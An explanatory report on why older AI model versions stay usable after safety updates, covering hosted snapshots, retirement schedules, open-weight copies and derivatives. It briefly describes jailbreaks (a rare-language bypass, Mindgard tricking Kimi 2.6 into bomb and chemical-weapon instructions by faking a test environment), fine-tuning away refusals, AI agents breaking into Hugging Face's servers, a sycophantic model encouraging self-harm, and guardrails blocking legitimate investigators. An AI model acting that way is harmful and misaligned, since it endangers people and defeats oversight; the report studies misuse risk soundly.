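# Why older AI models stay usable after safety updates, and what removing them does to misuse risk

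## What a safety update changes and what it leaves in place

A safety update is a change meant to make an AI model safer, such as making it less willing to explain how to make a nerve agent or harder to trick into explaining it. Developers of the large language models behind today's chatbots make such changes throughout a model's life. When an update involves further training, it produces a new file and leaves the old one unchanged, faults included. The old file will run just as well years later. Whether anyone can still use it depends on who has a copy, and how safely they can use it depends partly on the safeguards between that copy and the user.

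### What the file contains

A language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple, connected units. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes training as a long series of corrections in which the model makes a mistake on an example and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. When training stops, the developer saves the weights. Each saved set is a version of the model, also called a checkpoint, and a version that a service offers under a dated name is a snapshot.

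Answering a question uses a model's weights but does not change them. A chatbot that appears to remember last week's conversation normally does so because the software around it adds old notes to the new request. Only more training changes a version, so it does not become safer or less safe through use.

Developers add most of what people call a model's safety late in training. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model broad knowledge, some of it dangerous. Next comes fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which costs far less and can add an ability or change a habit. Safety training is largely fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to behave as its developer intends. In the most common method, people rate the model's answers and the training rewards the kind of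 answer they rate highly. In another, developers collect jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get a model to answer what it was trained to refuse, and train the model to refuse those too. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it. Attackers keep finding new wordings, so developers keep retraining, and each round adds a new version of the model and leaves an older one behind.

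A little notation makes the central point plain. Let W be the list of old weights. Safety training works out a list of changes, Δ, and the developer saves the result under a new name:

W′ = W + Δ

W is still on the disk after the update. The developer can delete its own copies of W, but the update doesn't change anyone else's. Anyone who has W can also compute a different Δ that weakens the refusals, and save that instead. A model made this way is a derivative, as is one made by merging two models' weights or compressing them to run on smaller machines. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA, which says that fine-tuning, merging and compressing can each weaken a model's protections while its performance on ordinary tasks holds up.

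Some safety measures cannot be applied to an existing model. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the pre-training data so that the model never learns it, but must do so before training the model. For a model already trained on hazardous virology papers, for example, the nearest substitute is "unlearning", further training meant to suppress particular knowledge. Researchers have so far struggled to make unlearning robust, and it too produces a new version of the model.

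### Safety outside the file

Safeguards can also sit outside the weights, in the software and staff around the model. Bengio and colleagues separate safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from external safeguards, which work while people are using the model. They also distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing.

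A request to such a system typically passes through several stages. It reaches the operator's servers from an account, which the operator may have linked to a verified identity. A filter, often a smaller model, examines the text and can block it. If the request gets through, the main model writes an answer, and a second filter can examine that answer before the user sees it. Other software monitors for patterns across many conversations, and the operator can close an account that looks malicious. The operator usually also sends the model standing instructions on how to respond, which accompany each request.

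Filters and monitoring don't change a model's weights, so an operator can put a filter designed this year in front of a two-year-old version without retraining it. This is also a safety update, and it reaches every user of the old version at once. But filters use computing power on every request, and when an attack gets past them, the only protection left is the refusals already trained into the old version. Monitoring also misses some misuse, particularly when a user splits a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. Because no single layer is reliable, Bengio and colleagues favour putting a safety-trained model behind both filters and monitoring. Adding new filters to an old version updates part of this protection but leaves the model's own safety training out of date.

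People who run a model from downloaded weights start with far fewer safeguards. Developers often distribute the weights as bare files, and whoever runs them has to supply the filters, monitoring and standing instructions, or do without. Microsoft and NVIDIA address their warning to businesses, which may not realise they have taken on this work. Someone planning a crime will leave the filters out. The two companies write that once other people hold the weights, safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable".

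A downloaded model keeps its safety training, which is part of the model file, but not the filters and account bans that run on the company's servers. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos says safeguards are "effectively meaningless" once users can take a model home. That is right about filters and account bans but too strong about safety training. Another expert in the article notes that most open and closed models go through some safety training. A freshly downloaded copy will therefore refuse many harmful requests until someone makes the effort to stop it. Many users have neither the skill nor the wish to do that, so the concern is the determined minority.

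People sometimes have legitimate reasons to leave the filters out. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the guardrails on advanced hosted models blocked Hugging Face's own investigators because they misclassified the investigators' work as an attack. The investigators used open-weight models instead.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes model weights and also runs its own online service, made this distinction company policy in December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company now assesses downloadable models separately from its online service. It tests models being considered for download without the service's safeguards, since anyone who downloads them could run them that way. Approval for the online service does not count as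 approval for download. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that the online service's filters do not necessarily accompany a copy that runs elsewhere, so testing the public chatbot would be a poor guide to how the model behaves without them.

### From internal use to public download

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open, and later writers have mostly adapted her scale. At the closed end, only the company that owns the model can use it. A less closed arrangement lets the public use the model through one app, as with the image generator Midjourney. An API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model, makes it available to thousands of products that the developer did not build. Some developers also let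 customers fine-tune a model through the API. The resulting derivative sits on the developer's servers, but a later safety update to the parent model does not change the derivative unless someone rebuilds it.

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, as Meta does with Llama 4 and DeepSeek does with R1. The most open releases also include the training data and code. Only these releases, when they carry a permissive licence, resemble what programmers mean by open source, so "open-weight" is the more accurate name for most downloadable models.

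Vetted access, where the developer approves each user, can fall at different points on the scale. A developer can vet API customers and keep the weights private. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises an influential version of this idea, Shevlane's "structured access", in which people use a model through a controlled interface and the developer can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke permission. A developer can also vet people and then let them download the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger and colleagues, 2023) uses "non-gated downloadable" for models that anyone may download, which implies that there is a gated kind too. Gating limits who gets the first copies, but the developer has no technical means of recalling them if an approved user turns out to be careless.

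*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) draws a red line on the scale where a model's weights become publicly available. This point matters more than any other on the scale for the persistence of old versions. Until a model reaches it, the developer can update its filters, withdraw API access, watch for misuse or shut the model down, but afterward it can do none of these things to the copies that others hold. In this report, a hosted model is one that people can reach only through a service whose operator keeps the weights (many sources say "closed"), and an open-weight model is one whose weights are publicly available.

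| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the file | The operator | The developer and everyone who has downloaded it |
| Who can change it | The operator; customers only where it sells fine-tuning | Anyone with a copy, for that copy |
| Who can switch it off | The operator, for all users at once | Each person or company running a copy, for that copy |
| Who can see its use | The operator, through its logs and monitoring | Whoever runs the copy; the developer sees only its own service |

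An open-weight model can also run as a service, on the developer's website or another company's servers, and whoever operates that service has the powers in the table's middle column, but only over that service. DeepSeek could switch off a model on its own site without affecting any downloaded copies. A hosted model belongs in the middle column only as long as its weights stay secret, because someone who stole them would have the same kind of file as someone who had downloaded an open model. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, though they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

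### One flaw under both kinds of release

Suppose a developer launches a model on 1 March. On 1 April a researcher reports that the model refuses to explain how to make a certain poison when asked in English, but explains it when asked in a language that was rare in its safety training. Researchers have used languages such as Swahili to get past refusals in real models.

If the model is hosted, the developer can search any logs it has kept of March's conversations for the trick, close the accounts of people who seem to have used it in earnest, and estimate how far the problem has spread. It then extends its filters to the neglected language, which protects every user of the March version without changing the model's weights. Meanwhile, its engineers write several hundred examples of the failure, train a copy of the model to refuse them, check that the training has not damaged anything else,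 and save the result as the April version.

The service now has two versions. The developer can move users of its own app to the new one overnight. Businesses whose software requests the March snapshot by name will keep receiving it until they change the name or the developer withdraws it. Withdrawal usually has two steps. The developer first deprecates the version by announcing that it will be removed, then retires it after a notice period, when requests to it start to fail. Until retirement, the March weights still contain the flaw, and the filter in front of them has to keep working.

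Something close to the first half of this story has happened. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used its hosted model, Claude, in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News notes that Anthropic could do this partly because it runs the system on which the misuse took place.

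Now suppose that the developer published the weights on 1 March. It can still train and publish an April version, and if it runs a website it can filter requests there. But it has no logs from other people's machines, so it cannot tell who, if anyone, used the trick on them in March. Many people already have the March version. A software company may hear of the flaw and switch to the April version within a week, while a student with the March version on a laptop may never hear of it. Another firm may keep selling access to the March version because its customers like it, and a person who wants the poison has good reason to keep it.

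That person may not need the flaw. With some skill and modest equipment, he could fine-tune away the refusals in any language, from the April version as well as the March one. The flaw is of most use to people who can type a question but could not retrain a model. A company can cut off their access to the March version if it hosts the model, but not if it has published the file. The harm also depends on what else these people could use. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If a dozen other models explain the same poison, the March copies add little risk.

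Researchers at the security firm Mindgard took a week to jailbreak Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. They tampered with its standing instructions and persuaded it that it was running in a test environment. It then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. Mindgard says it alerted Moonshot but had received no reply when CBS News reported the jailbreak. Even if Moonshot had responded quickly, it could have fixed only its own service and later releases, since anyone running a downloaded copy controls that copy's standing instructions.

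## How hosted services keep old versions running

A developer that hosts its model could move every user to a safer version within hours, but it rarely does because many of its customers are businesses that have built products on the old version. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the biggest sellers of hosted models, let these businesses keep using an old version through the API for months or years after releasing a newer one. Both companies publish the dates when they plan to end access.

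### Fixed names and moving names

The operator names each version at launch, and customers' software must include that name in every request. A snapshot's name contains its date, as in gpt-5-2025-08-07 or claude-opus-4-5-20251101. Anthropic's more recent names, such as claude-opus-4-6, have no date but also refer to one fixed set of weights.

Operators also offer aliases, which are names that point to a snapshot until the operator redirects them to another. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company introduced the alias chat-latest on 28 May 2026 and updated the snapshot behind it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. A customer whose software requests chat-latest gets each new version, and any new safety training, without changing any code. OpenAI suggests using the alias to try improvements and recommends its named models for finished products.

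Other aliases rarely change. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the name gpt-4 still pointed to gpt-4-0613, a snapshot from June 2023. Programmers who requested "gpt-4" expecting an up-to-date model were getting one that was three years old.

A named snapshot keeps the same weights, but the provider can still change the software around them. In August 2025, a faulty upgrade to the software that runs Anthropic's models made Claude Opus 4.1 worse at some requests for 56.5 hours, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded on his blog. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna read images, and advised customers who send images to rerun their tests. New filters reach users of an old version in the same way, but corrections made in new weights do not.

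### Why businesses stay on an old version

A business "pins" a version by writing a snapshot's name into its software. An insurer, for example, might send each new claim to a model with two pages of instructions and expect a completed form that another program can read. Its engineers may have spent weeks adjusting the instructions until the pinned version filled in the form correctly. A newer model might be better at almost everything and still write dates in a different format, or refuse to summarise a claim that describes an assault. *The change, and the date that matters* (2026), a migration guide from the consultancy Private DevOps, warns that refusals, formatting and the use of outside tools can all change "without a single error in your logs". The insurer may discover the problem weeks later, when a customer complains.

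Refusals belong on that list because a safety improvement can seem like a fault to a business. When OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT, one user quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) complained that no newer model was usable for cybersecurity research. The user did not explain why, but if the newer models refuse more of that work, honest researchers and attackers have the same reason to prefer the old one.

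Switching can also mean changing code and paying more. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a guide for programmers, notes that GPT-5 accepted a "minimal" setting for how long it should reason, and that the newer GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do not list it. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input and 2.5 times as much for output. TecAdmin suggests trying the cheaper GPT-6 Luna first, which means more testing.

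The recommended replacement can change while a customer is testing it. For GPT-5, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.5 in mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol by August, GPT-6.1 Sol by mid-November and GPT-6.2 Sol by 1 December. A firm that began testing in the summer would have ended up with a model that OpenAI no longer recommended. Customers can reasonably respond by waiting until the old version's last few weeks, which means they use it for longer.

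Staying on an old model can cost more than switching. OpenAI listed gpt-4-0314, the first GPT-4 snapshot, at $30 per million tokens of input and $60 per million of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). GPT-5, one of its recommended replacements, cost $1.25 and $10. Anyone still using gpt-4-0314 was paying 24 times as much for each token of input, either because they valued unchanged behaviour that highly or because they hadn't checked the cost. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4o also cost more than some stronger successors, but noted that applications where speed is critical might need retuning before they could switch.

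Pinning also affects people outside the businesses that do it. The insurer's customers cannot choose which version answers them and probably cannot find out which one it is. Someone looking for a model with weaker refusals might be able to use a public chatbot built on the old snapshot without an account with the model's developer, in which case the operator's filters would be the only remaining barrier.

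Customers who have paid to fine-tune a model are even harder to move to a newer one. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, which will accept no new jobs after 6 January 2027. After that date, customers won't be able to use the service to rebuild their models on a newer, safer base. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until the day OpenAI shuts down the base models, so they have good reason to keep using them until then.

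### From legacy status to retirement

Before announcing a retirement date, an operator may label a version "legacy". In August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic used the word for a version that would receive no more updates and that customers should expect to lose. Neither company defined "updates", so it is unclear whether new filters would count. OpenAI had dropped the label by November. Anthropic keeps it, but in early December its list of current and recently retired models marked none as legacy. The list described Claude Opus 4.6 as active, which Anthropic defines as "fully supported and recommended for use", although the company had released four newer Opus models by then.

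When an operator deprecates a version, it names a retirement date, emails customers who use the version and suggests a replacement. It can also stop accepting new users, so that someone who learns of a weakness in the old version cannot simply sign up to exploit it. In early 2026, Anthropic's definition of deprecation included closing the model to new customers. By December, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defined a deprecated model as "still functional but no longer recommended" and did not mention turning new customers away.

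On the retirement date, some sellers redirect requests for the old model to a newer one instead of letting them fail. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reported in November that Google would send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models from 1 December. Redirection moves even customers who missed the retirement emails, so safety updates made in new weights reach people who would otherwise have waited to switch. It also imposes the untested change in behaviour that they pinned a version to avoid.

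The two developers' published rules differ most in how much notice they promise.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | Six months for generally available models; three months for specialised variants and image generators; as little as two weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models |
| Faster retirement for safety | Allowed | No exception stated |
| Earliest retirement date for active models | None published | Usually one year after launch |
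| After the date | The standard API rejects requests; some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity | Requests fail; Anthropic preserves the weights |

OpenAI has not always given six months' notice. On 14 October 2026 it announced that the remaining dated snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. Its rules allow shorter notice when "safety or compliance concerns" require it, but the company gave no reason in this case. Other models announced that month, including GPT-5.1, got the full six months.

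Dedicated capacity means that a customer pays for machines reserved for its own use. OpenAI offers it "in some cases," through its sales team, to developers who want an old model after its shutdown date. A version can therefore disappear from the public price list and still run for a corporate customer. This is much less risky than selling access openly, because OpenAI knows who the customer is, though the customer's own product may give the public access to the old model.

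Retiring a model also leaves its weights intact. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past models available again, as it has done with Claude Opus 3.

A company can remove a model from its app and keep it available through its API. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but made no changes to the API, where two GPT-4o snapshots will stay available for eleven months after that date. GPT-5.6 will leave ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, but as of mid-November, OpenAI's list of upcoming API shutdowns had no date for it.

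### How long versions last

OpenAI released gpt-4-0314 on 14 March 2023 and shut it down on 26 March 2026. The three years to 14 March 2026 contain 3 × 365 + 1 days, because 2024 was a leap year, and the last stretch adds 12:

1,096 + 12 = 1,108 days

On 13 June 2023, when the snapshot was 91 days old, OpenAI announced newer versions and said it would retire this one in June 2024 at the earliest. From 10 January 2024, only existing users could keep using it. OpenAI did not set a firm retirement date until 26 September 2025, when it gave six months' notice. The snapshot ran for 651 days beyond the earliest date in the original announcement. However, no new customer could start using it through OpenAI for 806 of its 1,108 days, so it was a good deal harder to access than its long life suggests.

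Claude Opus 4.5 will be available for a much shorter time, 424 days in total. Anthropic launched it on 24 November 2025 and had promised to keep it for at least a year. On 23 November 2026, one day before that year was up, the company announced that it would retire the model on 22 January 2027, giving the minimum 60 days' notice its rules require.

The companies' different rules explain part of the gap, but hosted models also seem to be being retired sooner. If both shut down on schedule, OpenAI's August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o will have been available for 891 days and the original GPT-5, from August 2025, for 491. Anthropic kept Claude Haiku 3 available for more than two years and Claude Opus 4.1 for one. A flaw in the weights of a recent hosted model therefore has less time to cause harm, at least through the developer's own API.

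OpenAI carried out the largest recent round of shutdowns on schedule. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that the company switched off old versions of GPT-4 and o1 on 23 October 2026. TecAdmin confirms that o3-mini and o4-mini were shut down the same day, and by mid-November OpenAI had removed the whole group from its list of coming shutdowns. OpenAI is due to shut down the next group, which includes the original GPT-5 and o3, on 11 December 2026. That date was unchanged on 1 December, when TecAdmin told readers they had about ten days to switch.

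### Separate dates at the cloud companies

Many businesses reach these models through a cloud company rather than the developer. Anthropic's retirement dates cover its own API and the services it operates on other companies' clouds, including Microsoft Foundry. Amazon sets its own schedule for Amazon Bedrock, and Google sets its own for the version of Claude it manages on Google Cloud. Their dates sometimes match Anthropic's. For example, Google Cloud promises to keep Claude Opus 4.6 until at least 5 February 2027, the same date Anthropic gives.

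Microsoft sets its own retirement dates for the OpenAI models it hosts. An answer on Microsoft Learn, the company's help site, gave 31 March 2026 for standard deployments of the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o and 1 October 2026 for other deployments. OpenAI will keep the same snapshot on its own API until January 2027, so a Microsoft customer on a standard deployment would have lost it more than nine months before a customer who bought it directly from OpenAI. *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, from Change Radar, which tracks such notices, adds that Microsoft planned to start upgrading standard GPT-4o deployments automatically on 9 March.

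People can therefore sometimes rent a version after its developer's announced retirement date, until the last seller stops offering it. A developer worried about a particular weakness has to get every cloud company that runs the model to act, and a customer who prefers the old version can check who still sells it. The number of sellers is also growing. In June 2026, OpenAI's models also became available on Amazon Bedrock. Even so, getting a few large companies with contracts, logs and the ability to shut a model off to act is far easier than finding every copy of a downloaded file.

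### How much use old versions get

The best public usage figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes customers' requests to many developers' models. 凤凰网's *离谱！道德绑架就能让Claude生成色情内容* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives OpenRouter's numbers for August 2026. On one day, Claude Opus 4.6 received about 1.17 million requests and processed about 46 billion tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 peaked at about 5 million requests in a day, with about 39 billion tokens. Opus 4.6 had been Anthropic's strongest model earlier that year. In August it was one of the older Claude models that testers talked into writing sexual content.

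Haiku 4.5 was ten months old in August but was still the newest of Anthropic's small, cheap models, so its heavy use does not show that customers were staying with an outdated version. Opus 4.6 is better evidence, because Anthropic was already selling three newer Opus models. OpenRouter's *Anthropic* (2026), the marketplace's page for Opus 4.6, showed about 22 billion tokens a day just after the model's launch in February. By August it was handling roughly twice that. Usage in a launch week is a low starting point, so the comparison does not establish that demand was still growing, but it does show that customers were still using Opus 4.6 after its successors arrived.

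Those numbers cover only requests that pass through OpenRouter. They leave out businesses that buy directly from Anthropic or from a cloud company, and those businesses may behave differently.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reproduced figures from Ramp, a corporate credit-card company that estimates AI model use from the bills of 70,000 businesses. In July 2026, Opus 4.8 took 28.0 percent of those businesses' spending on Anthropic's models. Opus 4.6 took 6.9 percent, four times the share of its immediate successor, Opus 4.7. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 took 1.3 and 0.7 percent. All the versions that Anthropic had replaced before July took about 19 percent. The published shares add up to only 63 percent, so replaced versions made up about 30 percent of the spending that Ramp tied to a named model.

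Spending understates the use of cheap models. Haiku 4.5 accounted for only 1.0 percent of spending in Ramp's figures, yet at its August peak it received several times as many requests on OpenRouter as Opus 4.6 did on the day reported. These figures show that old hosted versions can still have more than a handful of users. Neither measure separates harmless use from misuse, but nearly all of this traffic is presumably ordinary work.

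Most people in an app use whatever model appears first, so the operator can move nearly all of them to a new model by changing the default. Before GPT-4o left ChatGPT, only 0.1 percent of users picked it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). But software that requests a model by name keeps requesting the old one until a programmer changes the name in the code.

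### Why operators retire versions anyway

To answer quickly, a model needs its weights loaded into the memory of specialised chips. Chips holding Opus 4.6 cannot answer a request for Opus 5.5 until the operator loads different weights, so each version on sale ties up machines of its own. The operator also has to keep some of them ready when few requests arrive. If F is the daily cost of keeping a version ready, n the number of requests that day and v the extra cost of answering one request, the average cost per request is:

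c = F/n + v

Suppose that running an old version has a fixed cost, F, of $10,000 a day and a further cost, v, of one cent per request. At a million requests a day, each request costs two cents. If customers leave and requests fall to 10,000 a day, each costs $1.01. The operator could raise the price, but newer models on the same price list are often better and cheaper, so it is simpler to close the old version and use its chips for a new one.

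Anthropic says it retires models to ensure capacity for new releases. OpenAI told ChatGPT users in November 2026 that it would generally retire models "two generations back" because doing so "frees up compute" for more capable ones. When it announced in September 2025 that it would retire gpt-4-0314 and several other snapshots, it cited their declining usage.

This pressure removes the least-used versions first, and how much a version is used may have little to do with how dangerous it is. A version that gets a million requests a day can earn enough to cover the cost of its machines even if its refusals are weak, while one with stronger refusals that nobody uses will be removed sooner. OpenAI's safety exception lets it depart from that order, but it has to choose to do so, and that would mean taking a pinned version away from paying customers.

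Each retirement also leads some of those customers to look for a model that no supplier can withdraw. TecAdmin lists the coming shutdowns, then suggests a way to avoid forced migrations. For work that does not need the newest hosted model, it recommends downloading an open-weight model and running it on your own server, where it "never gets retired".

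## Why published weights cannot be recalled or updated

A developer cannot retire a model that people have downloaded, because only those who hold the copies can retire them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published later that year, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The GPT-4o case also shows that the older version is sometimes the safer one, and OpenAI could restore it because it still had the weights.

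Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can carry out a "wholesale rollback" of existing copies of published weights, and that the developer cannot guarantee that people will adopt an update. The first problem matters mainly for people who want the old model's weaknesses, and the second for honest users, who may never hear of the update or may not want to redo their testing.

### How one file becomes many

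The developer that published a flawed model on 1 March would probably have uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models. The developer can replace the files on its own page there, attach a warning, make people apply for access or delete the page. It can also see how many times people have downloaded the model.

Each downloaded copy sits on the downloader's own disk and runs without an internet connection. The developer can count downloads but can't see whether someone uses the model every day for five years or tries it once and forgets about it. Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, and the safety organisation Concordia AI have written a guide to managing the risks of these models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept that developers can only work from indirect signs after release.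 For instance, developers can watch the derivatives that people post publicly, or study how criminals misuse similar hosted models and assume they misuse downloaded ones in similar ways.

Anyone with a copy can also upload it to another site or share it through a file-sharing network, and the developer's figures do not include downloads from those sources. The developer can ask a site's operator to remove the file, and Bengio and colleagues think that removal from the big hosting sites deters many casual wrongdoers. A determined person can still find a copy elsewhere.

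Many users never touch the developer's original file because it is too big for their machines. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, which is two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes. Compressing each weight to 4 bits reduces that to:

8 billion × 0.5 bytes = 4 gigabytes

A file of that size fits in an ordinary laptop's memory, and the model's answers usually get only a little worse. Volunteers and small companies compress many of these models and post the results on their own pages. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Among models uploaded in the last year of that period, lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models, had the largest share of downloads at 16.4 percent, followed by DeepSeek at 9.6 percent.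 The original developer cannot edit a repackager's page, so a correction reaches the page's users only if the repackager compresses the new version too.

People fine-tune a published model, and others then fine-tune the result. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced such families among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of its examples, IBM's language model Granite 3.1, had 146 known derivatives. Only 18 of them came directly from IBM's file, 13 as compressed copies and five as fine-tuned models. Two of the fine-tuned models had derivatives of their own, and the family spanned five generations. IBM can find these models because their makers named the parent model, but it cannot alter them, and it has no way to find derivatives built privately.

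Copies inside other products are the hardest to trace. A company might build a compressed derivative of a model into a customer-service tool and sell the tool to a hundred shops. The shops may not know which model it uses, and the model's developer may not know the tool exists. The tool also inherits any flaws in the model. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products rely on a few popular models, one uncorrected flaw can make them all fail in the same way.

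Researchers are working on ways to identify copies. A developer can train a model to give an unusual response to a secret phrase, or hide a faint pattern in the weights. Casper and colleagues also describe methods that compare two sets of weights to infer whether one came from the other, which could expose a derivative whose maker did not disclose the original model. Tse and colleagues say people can defeat both kinds of tracing with some effort. Even with a perfect method, the developer would only learn where a copy was and would still have to persuade its owner to act.

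### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta could do little to recall its LLaMA language models after their weights leaked in 2023. It announced the models, which had between 7 billion and 65 billion weights, on 24 February. Meta did not intend to publish the weights. Researchers had to apply for access, Meta considered each application separately, and the licence ruled out commercial use. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who have a file send pieces of it directly to people who want it. Because no central computer held the weights, Meta could not stop the sharing by asking a single operator to shut it down.

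Meta sent removal requests under US copyright law to sites that carried the weights or helped people get them. The code-sharing site GitHub took down a project that automated the download. These requests made the model harder to find, but the BitTorrent link kept working. Meta kept giving access to approved researchers, although by then anyone with the link could download the same files.

Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had written software that compressed LLaMA and ran it on a laptop. The makers of Vicuna, a popular chatbot fine-tuned from LLaMA, tried to respect Meta's licence by publishing only the difference between their weights and Meta's. Users had to add that difference to their own copy of LLaMA to get a working chatbot, but a leaked copy worked just as well as one Meta had approved.

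The episode shows that gated downloads are weak, because one careless or disloyal recipient can leak the files, and Meta had many recipients. The leak probably mattered less after July 2023, when Meta let nearly anyone download Llama 2, a better model, and people had less reason to look for the old files.

### Why a correction does not spread

A web browser can update itself because it is a program that regularly contacts its maker. A file of weights is a list of numbers, with no code that could check for a new version. The program that runs the weights might check, but its author decides whether it does, and that author is usually not the model's developer.

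Hugging Face's own software is a partial exception. When a program loads a model by name through it, the software normally checks for changed files and downloads them. A developer could therefore distribute corrected weights by putting them on the same page under the same name, much as OpenAI redirects an alias, but most developers give a new version its own page. Careful users also request one exact revision of a file, for the same reason that businesses pin a hosted snapshot. The check doesn't update mirrors, compressed copies on other people's pages, or copies on offline computers.

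So people usually have to hear about a corrected release, decide it is worth the trouble and install it themselves. A hobbyist may do this the same evening. A company that has built a product on the old version has to do the same testing as an OpenAI customer, but has no retirement date by which it must switch.

Derivatives are harder still to correct. Call the old weights W, as before, and suppose that a hospital has fine-tuned them to summarise medical notes. If D is the list of changes that its fine-tuning made, the hospital's model is:

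V = W + D

The developer now corrects its own model by making the changes Δ, and publishes W′ = W + Δ. The hospital's file still contains W + D. The surest remedy is to fine-tune W′ on the medical notes again, which takes the original training data, some computing power and a new round of tests. A shortcut is to work out what the developer changed and add it to the hospital's model:

V + (W′ − W) = W + D + Δ

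A computer can do this in minutes if both models have the same structure. But D and Δ may have changed many of the same weights for different purposes, so the sum may be worse at medical notes, or may refuse less reliably than W′ does. The hospital would have to test for both problems. The shortcut doesn't help if the developer's safer version is a new model trained from scratch, because the difference between two unrelated sets of weights is meaningless.

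In a family like Granite 3.1's, a correction would also have to pass through each generation of models. The owner of a fifth-generation model needs a corrected fourth-generation model to build on, or must repeat the earlier steps alone. Some of the people who made the intermediate models will have lost interest in them.

A developer could use its licence to require users to update, but licences tend to become less effective as models spread. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives drift towards more permissive licences, sometimes contrary to the parent model's terms. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, cites allegations that Chinese users had used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibits.

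### How much people use old copies

Nobody knows how many copies of an old model are still running. Researchers have counted downloads, mapped families of derivatives and scanned the internet for machines that run models, but all of these methods miss a great deal.

Download counts can overstate demand for old models. Models from before 2023 receive a disproportionate share of downloads in Hugging Face's raw figures, which Longpre and colleagues attribute to outdated automatic software. Their example is OPT-125M, a tiny language model that Meta published in 2022. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, use it in automatic tests, so computers download it repeatedly even though hardly anyone has a use for its answers.

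Longpre and colleagues cleaned the figures by counting at most one download of a model per user per day and ignoring downloads more than a year after the model was uploaded. The one-year cutoff suited their aim of finding out which developers were gaining ground, but it removes the downloads needed to measure how long models stay in use. The raw figures therefore exaggerate the use of old models, while the cleaned figures mostly leave it out. The exceptions are old models that somebody has uploaded again, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022 that came second among the uploads of 2024–25.

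New models become popular quickly. Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. But even a perfect download count would be a poor measure of use. For example, someone who downloaded a model in 2023 and has used it every day since adds nothing to this year's count, while a company that downloads a model once may serve a million customers with it.

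Family trees give some evidence of how long developers keep building on a model. Laufer and colleagues plotted the growth of the ten largest families on Hugging Face and found S-shaped curves, in which new derivatives appear slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Developers seem to move on to newer models after a while, though the derivatives they posted stay available. The trees include only models whose makers recorded a parent, and a third of the models on the site had no descriptive page. The trees also don't measure use, since a derivative with no users counts the same as one with thousands.

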